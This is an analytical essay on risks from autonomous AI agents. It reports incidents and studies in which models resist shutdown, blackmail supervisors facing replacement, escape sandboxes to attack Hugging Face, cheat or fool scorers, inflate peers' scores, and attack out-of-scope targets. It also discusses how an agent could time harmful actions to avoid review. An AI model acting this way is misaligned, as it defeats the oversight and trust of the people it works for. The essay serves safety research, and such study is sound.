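A reviewer who catches nine harmful actions in ten makes a short run fairly safe, but leaves a 39% chance of harm over 5,000 actions. To bring that back down to 0.5%, she would have to catch 99.9% of harmful actions. People probably catch far fewer. In Anthropic's experiment with a planted dangerous command, 13.6% of testers refused it. At that catch rate (c = 0.136), the chance of uncaught harm over 5,000 actions is still about 99%, so the review would make almost no difference.

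Better agents make fewer mistakes, but people also watch them less closely. In Conn (2017), *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, John Havens, who ran an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, cites research on systems such as self-driving cars showing that people stop paying attention when a system rarely has problems, then struggle to refocus when one occurs. This inattention could cancel out the gain in reliability. Under the formula, if nobody reviews an agent that is ten times as reliable (p = 0.0001), its rate of uncaught harm is the same as the original agent's under 90% review. The chance of at least one uncaught harm over 5,000 actions is again 39%.

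The formula treats all harms alike, from stopping the wrong test machine for an hour to deleting the customer database. It therefore gives stronger support to the claim that long runs will lead to accidents than to the claim that they will lead to a catastrophe.

### Errors that depend on each other

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one harmful action doesn't change the chance of another, but real errors often share a cause. Suppose an agent takes 5,000 actions per run and does nothing harmful in 99 runs out of 100, but in the remaining run it misreads its instructions at the start and takes 500 harmful actions. The average is still one harmful action in a thousand. Without review, the chance of any harm in a run is 1%, instead of the 99% it would be if errors were independent, but a run that causes harm includes 500 harmful actions. A manager who had seen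 only good runs would badly underestimate the harm a bad one could do.

A system with a persistent objective breaks the assumption in a more dangerous way, because it can choose when to act. Suppose 90% of the cloud agent's actions fall in office hours, when the manager checks every one, and the rest fall at night, when she checks none. If the agent errs at random, she catches nine harmful actions in ten. If its goal is to spare its own machine and it knows her hours, it can wait until night, and she catches none of its harmful actions even though c is still 0.9.

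Random spot checks would help, because the agent couldn't tell which actions would be checked. But they work only if getting caught has consequences for the agent. If the manager refuses each bad action she catches but lets the agent carry on, and each attempt has a 10% chance of getting through, the agent succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − 0.9^k, which is about 65% for ten attempts and 90% for 22. If she stops the agent the first time she catches it, the chance is 10%.

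The second part of Christiano's essay describes an extreme case of this. Training might produce systems that seek influence. They would behave well as long as that gained them more influence, and stop once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. 5,000 harmless actions by such a system would be little evidence that the next one would be harmless. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would by default. His argument depends on an objective acquired in training as well as on delegation, but people would still have granted the systems most of their influence in return for useful work.

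### Latitude that agents took at OpenAI

In both parts of Christiano's essay, people hand over control. In July 2026, however, agents at OpenAI took some control that nobody had given them. The main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR staff members wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization.

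OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to break into an assigned practice program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. The agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and its instructions limited it to one specified weakness in the program. OpenAI let the agents install software through an internal service, gave some of them budgets large enough to run for days, and left off many of the safeguards it uses in its products. It did not permit them to use the internet, communicate with one another, or attack anything else.

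The agents did all three. According to METR, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They gained control of some of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. The agents' written reasoning shows they recognized that the attack was out of scope. Some agents refused to take part, but of 533 that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined.

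METR inferred that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, the program that marked their work. Many had impossible tasks, because the specified weakness couldn't give them the hidden data. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject those answers. They hoped that material on Hugging Face would show them how to fool it. But OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

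The news report that described the agents as pursuing assigned goals was only partly right. OpenAI had asked them to solve each task in a particular way, but they tried to pass by any method. OpenAI found that attempts at complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had then reinforced them. It also believes that the unauthorized communication came from training in which agents were supposed to work together. If so, training had given the agents at least one objective, getting a high score, that usually matched the assigned goal but differed from it when a task was impossible.

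Seeking a high score doesn't fully explain why some agents knowingly risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. METR attributes participation in the attack partly to a general inclination to help peers. OpenAI reports that agents adopted goals from one another, and that some gave up on their own tasks to collect access and information for the group. One agent had doubts about running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent told it to. No person assigned these objectives, but nothing in either account suggests that an agent had chosen a final goal by reflection.

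The agents also behaved much as step 3 predicts. Access and information were useful for many of their aims, so they tried to get more of both. They did this for a test score, a much smaller goal than control over people. In his summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Many were interested in falsifying the records of their work, but their aim was to fool the automated scorer.

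These conclusions about motives are uncertain. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and six days at OpenAI, so they delegated much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators say they can't rule out that it misled them. They also didn't examine how training had produced the behavior, so that part of the explanation comes only from OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and that it wants companies to investigate the motives behind the most serious ones.

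### Unwritten limits in AISI's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in the same month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave them open internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' misuse filters. It did not intend them to act against real people or organizations.

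AISI found 19 such actions in ten of its 122 runs, which covered seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person who maintained it. A human maintainer refused the code. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm.

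AISI concluded that the agent acted to complete its assigned task. Some prompts contained mistakes that led agents to believe they couldn't succeed within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so these mistakes don't fully explain the behavior. AISI also can't yet tell when the agents understood that their actions were real, which matters for any judgment about their objectives. An agent that thinks it is deceiving a fictional character may misunderstand its situation rather than be willing to deceive people.

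Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent. Some later agents found and used accounts and material an earlier agent had left behind. The actions were therefore far from independent, and ten runs in 122 do not establish a steady 8% rate that would apply elsewhere.

AISI's agents used access that AISI had granted them, but for a purpose it hadn't considered. They didn't escape from their sandbox, as OpenAI's agents did, so their latitude was partly given and partly taken. In Conn's article, the psychologist Joshua Greene had asked how people can delegate anything to a flexible machine without delegating everything. A boss who tells an employee to solve a problem doesn't add that the employee mustn't break the law or spend all the company's money on it. AISI likewise hadn't told its agents not to deceive people, because such instructions hadn't seemed necessary for models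 with alignment training.

### Whether withholding latitude is enough

The risk argument doesn't strictly need latitude granted by people. Step 4 requires only that a system be in a position to act, whether people gave it the access or it took the access itself. In both incidents, though, the agents started with some access they had been given. OpenAI's agents exploited a service that OpenAI had provided for installing software, and AISI's agents already had internet access. An agent that is given less access needs more skill to get the rest.

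Limits can reduce the danger a great deal. OpenAI later tested how often a model would attack the surrounding computers during the same kind of task, and the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT could cut that rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may overstate the protection, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident and the next one may look different.

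But agents at OpenAI also got around limits that the company had imposed. After agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the company closed one route they had used and rebuilt the service. Within days, agents in the next round of tests had found another way to communicate and reach the internet. A limit in the instructions works only if the agent follows it, and a limit in software works only if the agent can't find a flaw in it. Software limits are therefore least reliable for agents that are good enough at finding flaws to be worth testing for that skill.

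People also have to respond when a limit fails. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or didn't act on. The failure was therefore partly at step 5, and tighter permissions alone wouldn't have fixed it. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

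Withholding latitude also has drawbacks, most obviously the time it takes people to supervise. If the manager spent 30 seconds on each of 5,000 actions, she would need nearly 42 hours, about a working week, and might as well have managed the bill herself. OpenAI paused a type of training that rewards successful attempts for its latest models intended for release, and moved staff to security and safety work. On 26 August its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, and the company reported significant costs and delays. AISI wants to restrict its agents' internet access but still needs realistic tests, because testers can't observe how an agent would use the internet if it has no access.

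The competitive cost is harder to deal with. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a firm that withholds latitude on its own may lose business to one that doesn't, and the world ends up with nearly as much delegation as before. Rules that bind all the firms would avoid this if governments could enforce them. To answer the worry about gradual disempowerment, the rules would also have to limit how much of the economy people hand over to AI, not just how each agent behaves.

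For a single firm, withholding latitude selectively makes more sense than requiring approval for everything. The finance manager could let her agent stop and start test machines all night, since anyone can restart them in the morning, but give it no access to the backups. That would cause her little inconvenience and prevent the worst accidents. It would protect her less well against an agent with a persistent objective, which might look for a way around the restriction. She should at least keep the permission controls on a system the agent can't reach, because an agent that can change its own permissions can give itself more latitude.

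## Tests for objectives that training produced and nobody assigned

The finance manager would restrict her agent differently if she knew whether it had a persistent objective of its own. She can't learn this from its ordinary logs, so a tester has to create situations in which an agent with such an objective would act differently from one without it.

### What a good test has to vary

A good test has two parts. The tester first holds the agent's latitude fixed and changes or removes the assigned goal. If the agent was serving that goal, its behavior should change, and if it was pursuing something else, the behavior should continue. The tester then holds the goal fixed and varies the latitude, for instance by dropping an approval requirement, to find out how much the restrictions were preventing.

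Suppose the tester schedules the cloud agent's machine for shutdown and counts how often the agent tries to cancel it. The tester varies whether the agent still has a report to finish or has finished all its work, and whether a person must approve changes to the schedule or the agent can make them alone. The table gives invented results for two agents, one whose only goal is to finish the report and one that training left with a tendency to stay on.

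| Situation | Cares only about the report | Tends to stay on |
|---|---|---|
| Report unfinished, approval required | 5% | 5% |
| Report unfinished, no approval | 60% | 60% |
| Report finished, approval required | 0% | 2% |
| Report finished, no approval | 0% | 60% |

A tester who varied only latitude, with the report unfinished, would see both agents go from 5% to 60% and couldn't tell them apart. A tester who varied only the goal, with approvals in place, would have to detect the difference between 0% and 2%, and would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt by the second agent. The difference is obvious only in the last row, where the task is finished and the agent has wide latitude.

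### Blackmail by models that faced replacement

The best-known experiment is Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes its most famous scenario. The experimenters gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails, from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

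TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) reports that Anthropic found misbehavior across 16 major models from several developers. The two main triggers were a threat to the model's continued operation and a conflict between its assigned goals and the company's plans. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), either trigger alone could cause misbehavior, and the models acted ethically when the experimenters removed both.

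The condition with a threat but no goal conflict comes close to the first half of the two-way test. If a model has no conflicting goal to defend and still resorts to blackmail when it learns it will be replaced, it seems to be protecting something nobody told it to protect. But a model with access to a company's email presumably has work to do there, and replacement would end that work, so removing the conflict doesn't remove every assigned goal. In a cleaner version, the experimenters would tell the model that its work was complete and then threaten to replace it.

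Many people object that such scenarios are contrived. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* describes two criticisms of this research. The first is that testers find the behavior by searching for it, so nobody knows how common it is in ordinary use. The second is that a model may act badly because it misunderstood something or had conflicting instructions. The blackmail scenario supplied a motive and the means, and DLA Piper notes that the models chose harm when they had no ethical option. The scenario is therefore a poor guide to how often office agents will blackmail people. But the models could still have accepted replacement, and the lack of a better option doesn't explain why they didn't.

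The models may have recognized the plot of a thriller in emails that revealed both a shutdown and an affair. A model that learned from human writing might continue that story as a novelist would. Removing the threat also removes the plot, so the comparison can't distinguish a tendency toward self-protection from a tendency to play the part. Either tendency would give a supervisor with a real inbox like this reason to worry. But a model that was only playing a part should accept replacement in less dramatic circumstances.

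The models could send emails by themselves in these scenarios, so the results also don't show what they would have attempted if a person had to approve each message.

### Shutdown in the middle of a math test

Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, ran a simpler test. As Thorstad recounts it, 13 models had to solve a list of math problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned them that the next use of the command would shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

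Palisade then added an instruction to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When the instruction told Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task, its resistance was 67%. Its resistance fell to 2% when Palisade wrote that shutdown should take priority over literally any other instruction.

Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives a very different result for Grok 4, whose resistance rose from 93% to 97% under stricter wording. Palisade tested its instructions in both the user's message and the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before it, so the two accounts may describe different placements. If so, Grok 4's behavior depended heavily on where the instruction appeared, which we wouldn't expect from a model with either a strong drive to survive or reliable obedience.

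For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team rebuilt the experiment to find out why models resist. The team ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five versions.

| Version | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| Original instructions, which don't mention shutdown | 7% |
| Advance notice that a shutdown may come and that the model must allow it | 84% |
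| Clear statement that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same statement, plus news that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

Google DeepMind used a stricter measure than Palisade. It counted Gemini as complying only if Gemini immediately ran the shutdown command, so a run in which it first saved its answers counted as a failure. The 7% compliance rate therefore doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the other 93% of shutdowns. In the second version, Gemini did sometimes try to disable the shutdown. Whenever it failed to comply in that version, it wrote in its reasoning about completing the task or at least keeping its progress.

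By the two-way standard, the last row is the most informative. The model had the same tools and original instructions, but its task was finished, and it stopped resisting. o3 and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of this version. These results are what one would expect if staying on was a subgoal of the math task. The tests could still have missed a rare tendency to resist, because a model that resisted in 0.3% of runs would have about a 5% chance of showing no resistance in 1,000. Even that rate would matter if a thousand firms shut their agents down every night.

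The third and fourth rows are weaker evidence about objectives. They show that Gemini's tendency to follow a clear instruction outweighed any preference for staying on, but they don't rule out such a preference. Google DeepMind accepts that its results and Palisade's are consistent with a mild preference for self-preservation, but argues that this environment is too sensitive to wording to measure one.

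One commenter on the post objected that the advance notice wasn't very ambiguous, since a person told to take a math quiz and to let anyone who came in take their pen wouldn't hide the pen. One of the researchers replied that the situation looked more like an escape room to the model, because the problems were trivially easy and the shutdown message was dramatic. Gemini's output raised the possibility that the message was part of the real challenge in 33% of the failed runs with the original instructions, and in 89% of those with advance notice. This supports the researcher's explanation, but it also means that a model can sabotage a shutdown because it treats the situation as a puzzle somebody has set.

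Another commenter argued that what the researchers called ambiguity was step 3 of the risk argument, because the model worked out that shutdown would stop it from finishing and acted on that. A researcher replied that resisting shutdown to protect one task differs from a general tendency, produced by training, that carries over from task to task. The researcher is right about where the objective came from, since the experiment's results can be explained without a trained-in wish to survive. But the commenter is right that the risk argument doesn't depend on such a wish.

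The two also disagreed about how much an instruction can fix. The researcher thought the worst long-term subgoals would be fairly easy to avoid if developers could tell a model which constraints outrank its task. The commenter expected developers would have to name each unwanted subgoal separately and would miss some. Google DeepMind's clarified instructions mentioned shutdown explicitly, so their success doesn't settle the disagreement.

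Thorstad gives several reasons not to infer from Palisade's work that future systems would resist shutdown during a catastrophe. It was one study of one task, the models did no significant harm by continuing, and clearer instructions removed the resistance. He also says that the problem lay largely with one model out of 13, which is fair for the runs that included an instruction to comply. In the runs without that instruction, three models resisted almost every time. More generally, he argues that an agent may have several goals at once, such as finishing a task and respecting people's preferences. Staying on can serve the first goal but conflict with the second, so showing that it helps with one goal doesn't show what the agent will do.

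### Consistent preferences without a task

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested language models without giving them a task to carry out. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders because a model may favor whichever option comes first.

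They then tested whether scores could predict each model's answers, as Brown and Young did with their maze agents, except that each outcome's score, its utility, varies around an average. If outcome x has mean utility μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and similarly for y, the probability that the model prefers x is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If x's mean is one unit higher and the two variances add up to 1, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

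Mazeika and colleagues also counted cycles, or circular preferences among three outcomes. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are cyclic. The rate was below 1% in the largest models. Larger models also had more definite preferences. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models, and report cases of models valuing their own existence above human well-being.

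The experiment meets one of the two conditions unusually well, since nobody had assigned a task that could explain the answers. Random noise can't explain them either. But consistency is limited evidence of values. An estate agent can rank a hundred houses by what buyers will pay without wanting to live in any of them. A model that had learned how people, or fictional AI systems, usually rank events could give consistent answers whether or not it was disposed to bring those events about. Larger models are better at nearly everything, including ranking consistently, so their greater consistency may only reflect general ability. Developers may also have trained in some of the preferences on purpose, which would make them assigned.

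The models also had almost no latitude, because they could only choose a letter. Brown and Young's agents at least had to go to the object they preferred. A language model that says it would prefer to go on existing hasn't done anything to make that happen. To connect stated preferences to actions, a tester could give the model an unrelated task and a chance to promote one of its highly ranked outcomes, then see whether it takes the chance more often as its permissions grow. *Utility Engineering* gives testers a list of outcomes to try, so they don't have to guess what a model might want.

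### Varying twelve factors at once

AISI's study comes closest to the full two-way test. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) measured how 12 features of a situation affect the rate of unsanctioned behavior, such as deleting messages that might lead people to restrict the AI system. According to AISI, the researchers ran more than 600,000 evaluations of 23 models in 11 environments, randomly switching the features on and off.

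AISI called six of the features strategic because they should matter to a system that protects itself and its goals, such as a threat to the model's operation, a conflict with its operators, and whether anyone is monitoring it. The other six, which included the date of the scenario and various instructions, shouldn't change the incentive to misbehave. Each group explained roughly half of the changes in behavior. AISI admits that this result is somewhat arbitrary, because a different choice of features might have produced a different split.

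The individual strategic features with the largest effects were an explicit goal, such as "global coordination", and a hint that the people involved had different aims. Each changed the odds of unsanctioned behavior by a factor of roughly 1.5. For example, if a model misbehaved in 10% of runs without an explicit goal (odds of 1 to 9), adding one would raise the rate to about 14% (odds of 1.5 to 9).

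In that example, most of the misbehavior would remain after the tester removed the explicit goal. An unassigned objective could account for what remains, but so could a misunderstanding or a leftover instruction in the scenario. The increase from 10% to 14% is easier to interpret. Because the experimenters supplied the goal, the increase suggests overzealous pursuit of an assigned goal. AISI thinks its results support the claim that earlier alarming cases partly reflect genuine misalignment. That seems right if misalignment includes excessive loyalty to an instruction, but the results don't show that the models had aims of their own.

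The study also varied latitude through its prompts, some of which encouraged the model to act independently and others to consult people when uncertain. Models were relatively sensitive to the difference. AISI classes this feature as non-strategic because it doesn't affect what a model would gain by misbehaving. A model that consults people when told to is following instructions, so the effect reveals little about hidden objectives. It does show that latitude can change the rate of misbehavior without any change in the goal.

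AISI found no clear overall trend with capability, but did find some evidence that more capable models respond more strongly to a conflict of goals. It doesn't know why the conflict has an effect. A model might be pursuing its goal against the people in the scenario, or the conflict might only draw its attention to the opportunity.

### Results from the models of 2026

In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra completed unrequested attacks on targets outside its task's scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

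Unclear instructions explain at most part of this, because Astra still occasionally attacked after AISI rewrote the prompt to list exactly what was in scope. Astra often asked for permission first, which Sol never did, and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgment. It sometimes took this as approval even though it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An agent with a secret objective would have had a reason not to ask, so the requests fit better with overzealous pursuit of the task. But Astra may have behaved differently because it saw signs of a simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation. An agent that suspects a simulation may not expect asking to do it any harm.

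OpenAI's own tests rank the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI's system card, the document that reports a model's test results, describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorized scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes an OpenAI result in which Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely to take destructive or unauthorized actions in realistic browsing and office settings.

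Both sets of results could be accurate, since a model can learn to stay within the kinds of limits it encountered in training and still cross unfamiliar ones. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. The disagreement shows that a single rate is weak evidence of a model's objectives. To learn why Astra attacked, a tester would have to give it the same tools and targets but a task that the attack couldn't help it complete.

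The Engadget article *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that Astra's successor solved that test in all 12 attempts. The test measured skill, so the result doesn't show whether the newer model is better at staying in scope.

AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic rejects scheming as the explanation for similar behavior in its model Mythos Preview and calls the model "goal-directed but insufficiently obedient". On this view, Mythos Preview tries to achieve what its user wants but sometimes treats safety measures as obstacles it can bend. This clearly describes overzealous pursuit of an assigned goal, but it is the developer's interpretation of its own product, and a model with its own objective might bend the same rules whenever they got in its way.

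It is more troubling that the most concerning behavior appeared only after Anthropic had begun using the model internally, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use, but found it hard to test long runs with network access in so little time. In terms of the two-way test, the review covered too little of the latitude the model would later have, so passing it was weak evidence of how the model would behave with more.

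Some of the newest findings concern models that protect other models. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* collects cases in which models helped others avoid shutdown, for example by inflating the other models' scores, often without any explicit incentive. If saving another model serves neither the assigned task nor the model's own survival, it is a good candidate for an unassigned objective. The models might have learned to help their peers from stories about loyalty or from training in teamwork, as OpenAI believes its agents learned to communicate, but that would explain how training produced the objective. A critic who denies that there was such an objective would need to show that the help served the assigned task, or that it stopped when the shutdown no longer resembled a familiar story.

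### Sorting the results

| Result | Most likely explanation | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to shutdown during the math test | Overzealous pursuit of an assigned goal | Whether a weak preference for staying on also plays a part |
| Mythos Preview's breaches of its limits | Overzealous pursuit, according to Anthropic | Whether the behavior would continue under a different task |
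| Consistent choices between outcomes | Preferences that no task explains | Whether models act on them |
| Blackmail without a goal conflict | Possibly an unassigned objective | Whether the models were protecting their work or playing a part |
| Protection of other models | Possibly an unassigned objective | Whether the help served some part of the task |
| Effects of AISI's twelve factors | Cannot tell the two apart | What causes the misbehavior that remains without an explicit goal |
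| GPT-6 Astra's out-of-scope attacks | Cannot tell the two apart | Whether Astra would attack when this doesn't help its task |

None of these results shows that a language model has a trained-in objective on the scale that step 3 requires. The evidence for overzealous pursuit of an assigned goal is stronger, partly because testers can detect it more easily. They know which goal they assigned and can remove it, but must guess at an objective that nobody wrote down.

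Researchers could check whether the two-way test works by deliberately planting an objective in a model. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post suggested repeating the shutdown experiment with a drive created by further training in place of the math task, and one of the researchers expected this to produce stronger resistance. If a second team that knew nothing about the planted drive could find it by varying the model's tasks and permissions, then finding nothing in an ordinary model with the same procedure would be much stronger evidence that training had not produced such an objective.

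## What a long unattended run adds to a model

If further training gave a model an objective, it would be there before the agent took its first step. A long unattended run, in which no person approves or watches the steps, might give an agent an objective in another way. The model doesn't change during the run, but the scaffold gives it more and more to read, including a record of what the agent has already done. We can see what this adds by building the cloud agent one part at a time.

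### Five stages of the cloud agent

| Stage | What goes into the model | What comes out | Does the aim last without a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | A question about the bill | Advice | No |
| Tool loop | The instruction and the results of the steps so far | Actions, then a closing message | Only until the loop ends |
| Stored notes | The same, plus notes from earlier runs | Actions and new notes | The notes last, but someone has to start the next run |
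| Standing instruction with triggers | The instruction, the notes and the event that woke the agent | Actions and notes at any hour | Yes, until someone cancels the instruction |
| Task list the agent writes itself | All of that, plus tasks the agent added earlier | Actions and further tasks | Yes, and the list can change without anyone deciding that it should |

After a single answer, the model retains nothing about the manager or her budget. Objectives learned in training do persist, because they are part of the model and can influence every answer it gives.

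In a tool loop, the goal persists because the scaffold software sends the $40,000 instruction to the model again on each pass, together with the latest results. Some products keep the loop going until the agent meets a condition. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (2026), a guide for software engineers, describes such a mode in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, which plans, acts, tests and reviews its work in cycles.

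Stored notes carry the aim from one run to the next. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) observes that this memory remains largely outside the model. The firm could therefore replace the model, and the new one would read the old one's notes and continue pursuing the same aim.

Once a clock or an event can start the agent, nobody has to keep the aim going. A scheduled backup script can also run unattended for years, but the agent can find new ways to serve its aim. If the finance manager leaves the firm and nobody cancels her instruction, the agent will go on cutting a bill that her successor may be happy to pay. Osmani lists outdated prompts among the risks of recurring work.

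When the agent also writes its own task list, it records its subgoals as lines in a file, much like the goal itself. It can then easily keep following a subgoal, such as the 30-machine limit, after the reason for it is gone.

Ferreira doubts that memory, tools and a planner are enough to give a system agency. Today's agents usually act in response to something external, such as a request, a schedule or a tool result, and a system with all three parts may still be unable to judge whether a situation calls for action. Akinrele and colleagues similarly find that agents depend on outside instructions and can't maintain goals over long interactions by themselves. Both points seem fair, but they do little to weaken the risk argument. A scaffold can maintain a goal for a model that couldn't do so alone, and an agent with poor judgment about when to act can still do damage when a timer activates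 it.

### AutoGPT, ChaosGPT and always-on agents

In 2023 programmers built something close to the last stage around OpenAI's GPT-4. Herd's post *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* describes two of these systems, AutoGPT and Baby AGI, in which the model works in a loop, breaking a goal into subtasks and working on them. Herd thought such loops might turn GPT-4's first signs of general intelligence into something much more powerful, though he wrote in haste and stressed that he was unsure.

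Somebody soon gave AutoGPT the goal of destroying humanity and called the result ChaosGPT. This shook a reader who commented on Herd's post. He had been imagining complicated ways an AI system's learned goals might go wrong, and now expected someone to simply tell a later version to destroy the world.

ChaosGPT's loop kept it pursuing its aim without anyone prompting it, but it was harmless. The model still had to make and carry out the plan, and models of that time were bad at long plans. If a plan has 50 steps that must all succeed and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, the whole plan works with probability 0.95^50, or about 8%. At 99.9% per step, the probability is about 95%. A loop does let a model read its error messages and try again, but this helps only if the model can work out what went wrong, and otherwise it may keep repeating the same mistake.

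The always-on agents of 2026 combine much the same parts with far better models. In the most advanced arrangement that Osmani describes, a manager agent starts when a new issue appears or at a scheduled time. It assigns tasks to worker agents, checks their output, retries failures and involves a person only in exceptional cases. Osmani thinks some people may already run hundreds or thousands of agents this way.

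These setups also include ways to limit a run. Like OpenAI, Osmani recommends a written scope for each run. The stopping condition should be something software can measure, such as "get this page to load in under a second" rather than "improve the user experience." This is sensible advice for getting good work out of a loop, but it also encourages people to give agents the kind of measurable stand-ins that worry Christiano.

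### Goals in files that people can read

Herd's title reflects the view that scaffolds change what people need to align. A model that only answers questions may pose little danger, while the same model run in a loop pursues goals for as long as the loop runs. On this view, making the model safe is useful but doesn't determine how the agent will behave.

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini draw a hopeful conclusion from the same architecture. People specify such an agent's goals in ordinary language, and the scaffold stores them in readable form. The agent then behaves as though it had beliefs and desires and planned accordingly, which makes it easier to predict. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that their argument doesn't require these beliefs and desires to be real mental states.

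They think this eases three alignment problems: rewarding the wrong thing, goal misgeneralization, and not being able to tell what a system is doing. The cloud agent's manager, for example, types her goal instead of designing a reward for it, so the agent doesn't have to learn the goal by trial and error, as the CoinRun agents did. If she wonders why it stopped a machine, she can read its notes.

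Investigators of the attack on Hugging Face learned much of what they know about the agents' motives from the agents' written reasoning. But a file shows only the goals that a person or the agent has written down, so a trained-in tendency to spare the agent's own machine may not appear there. The argument also weakens when developers train models on long tasks, because reward then shapes the agent's goals.

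A commenter on an online version of the paper raised the related problem of attacks on the model inside the agent. For example, an instruction hidden in a billing report might redirect the cloud agent without changing its goal file. Christiano had worried about such attacks in a similar scheme, and the defenses he proposed were burdensome.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument is also limited to catastrophes in which people lose control of an AI system. In a reply to a critic, Kirk-Giannini explains that it does not cover catastrophes that malicious people cause. ChaosGPT is therefore not a counterexample, since its goal was readable and a person had chosen it.

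Their view is most useful to the manager if she can change what the agent does by changing the text. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) describes a directly relevant experiment in which each agent managed a simulated investment fund for 15 steps under an instruction to maximize profit. The experimenters then changed the instruction to minimize carbon emissions instead, but left the record of the agent's earlier trades in place.

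The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. The "thinking" version of Sonnet, which reasons at length before it acts, did much better.

The experimenters changed the original instruction without telling the agent, and announcing the change might have worked better. Still, a manager using one of the models that failed could correct the goal file and see no change in behavior. She would also have to clear the record of past work.

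### Agents with no task

If a scaffold can maintain any goal it contains, leaving the goal out is one way to learn what the model contributes. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models from four companies in a loop, with a database for notes and a way to message a human operator. The prompt told each agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. Whenever an agent finished a reply, the software prompted it again with its own notes. Szeider ran each model three times, for ten cycles each time.

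None of the 18 agents sat idle. In seven runs the agent gave itself a project, in four it ran experiments on its own thinking, and in seven it developed a philosophy of its own nature. GPT-5 and o3 chose projects every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 chose philosophy every time. Grok 4 did something different in each of its three runs.

One o3 agent began with ant colonies and by the fifth cycle had proposed a variation on an ant-inspired route-finding method, using a "negative pheromone" to mark bad paths. It then worked out some of the mathematics, wrote code for a simulation it couldn't run, and found four bugs by stepping through the code in its reasoning. A Gemini agent wrongly predicted what it would do first in its next cycle.

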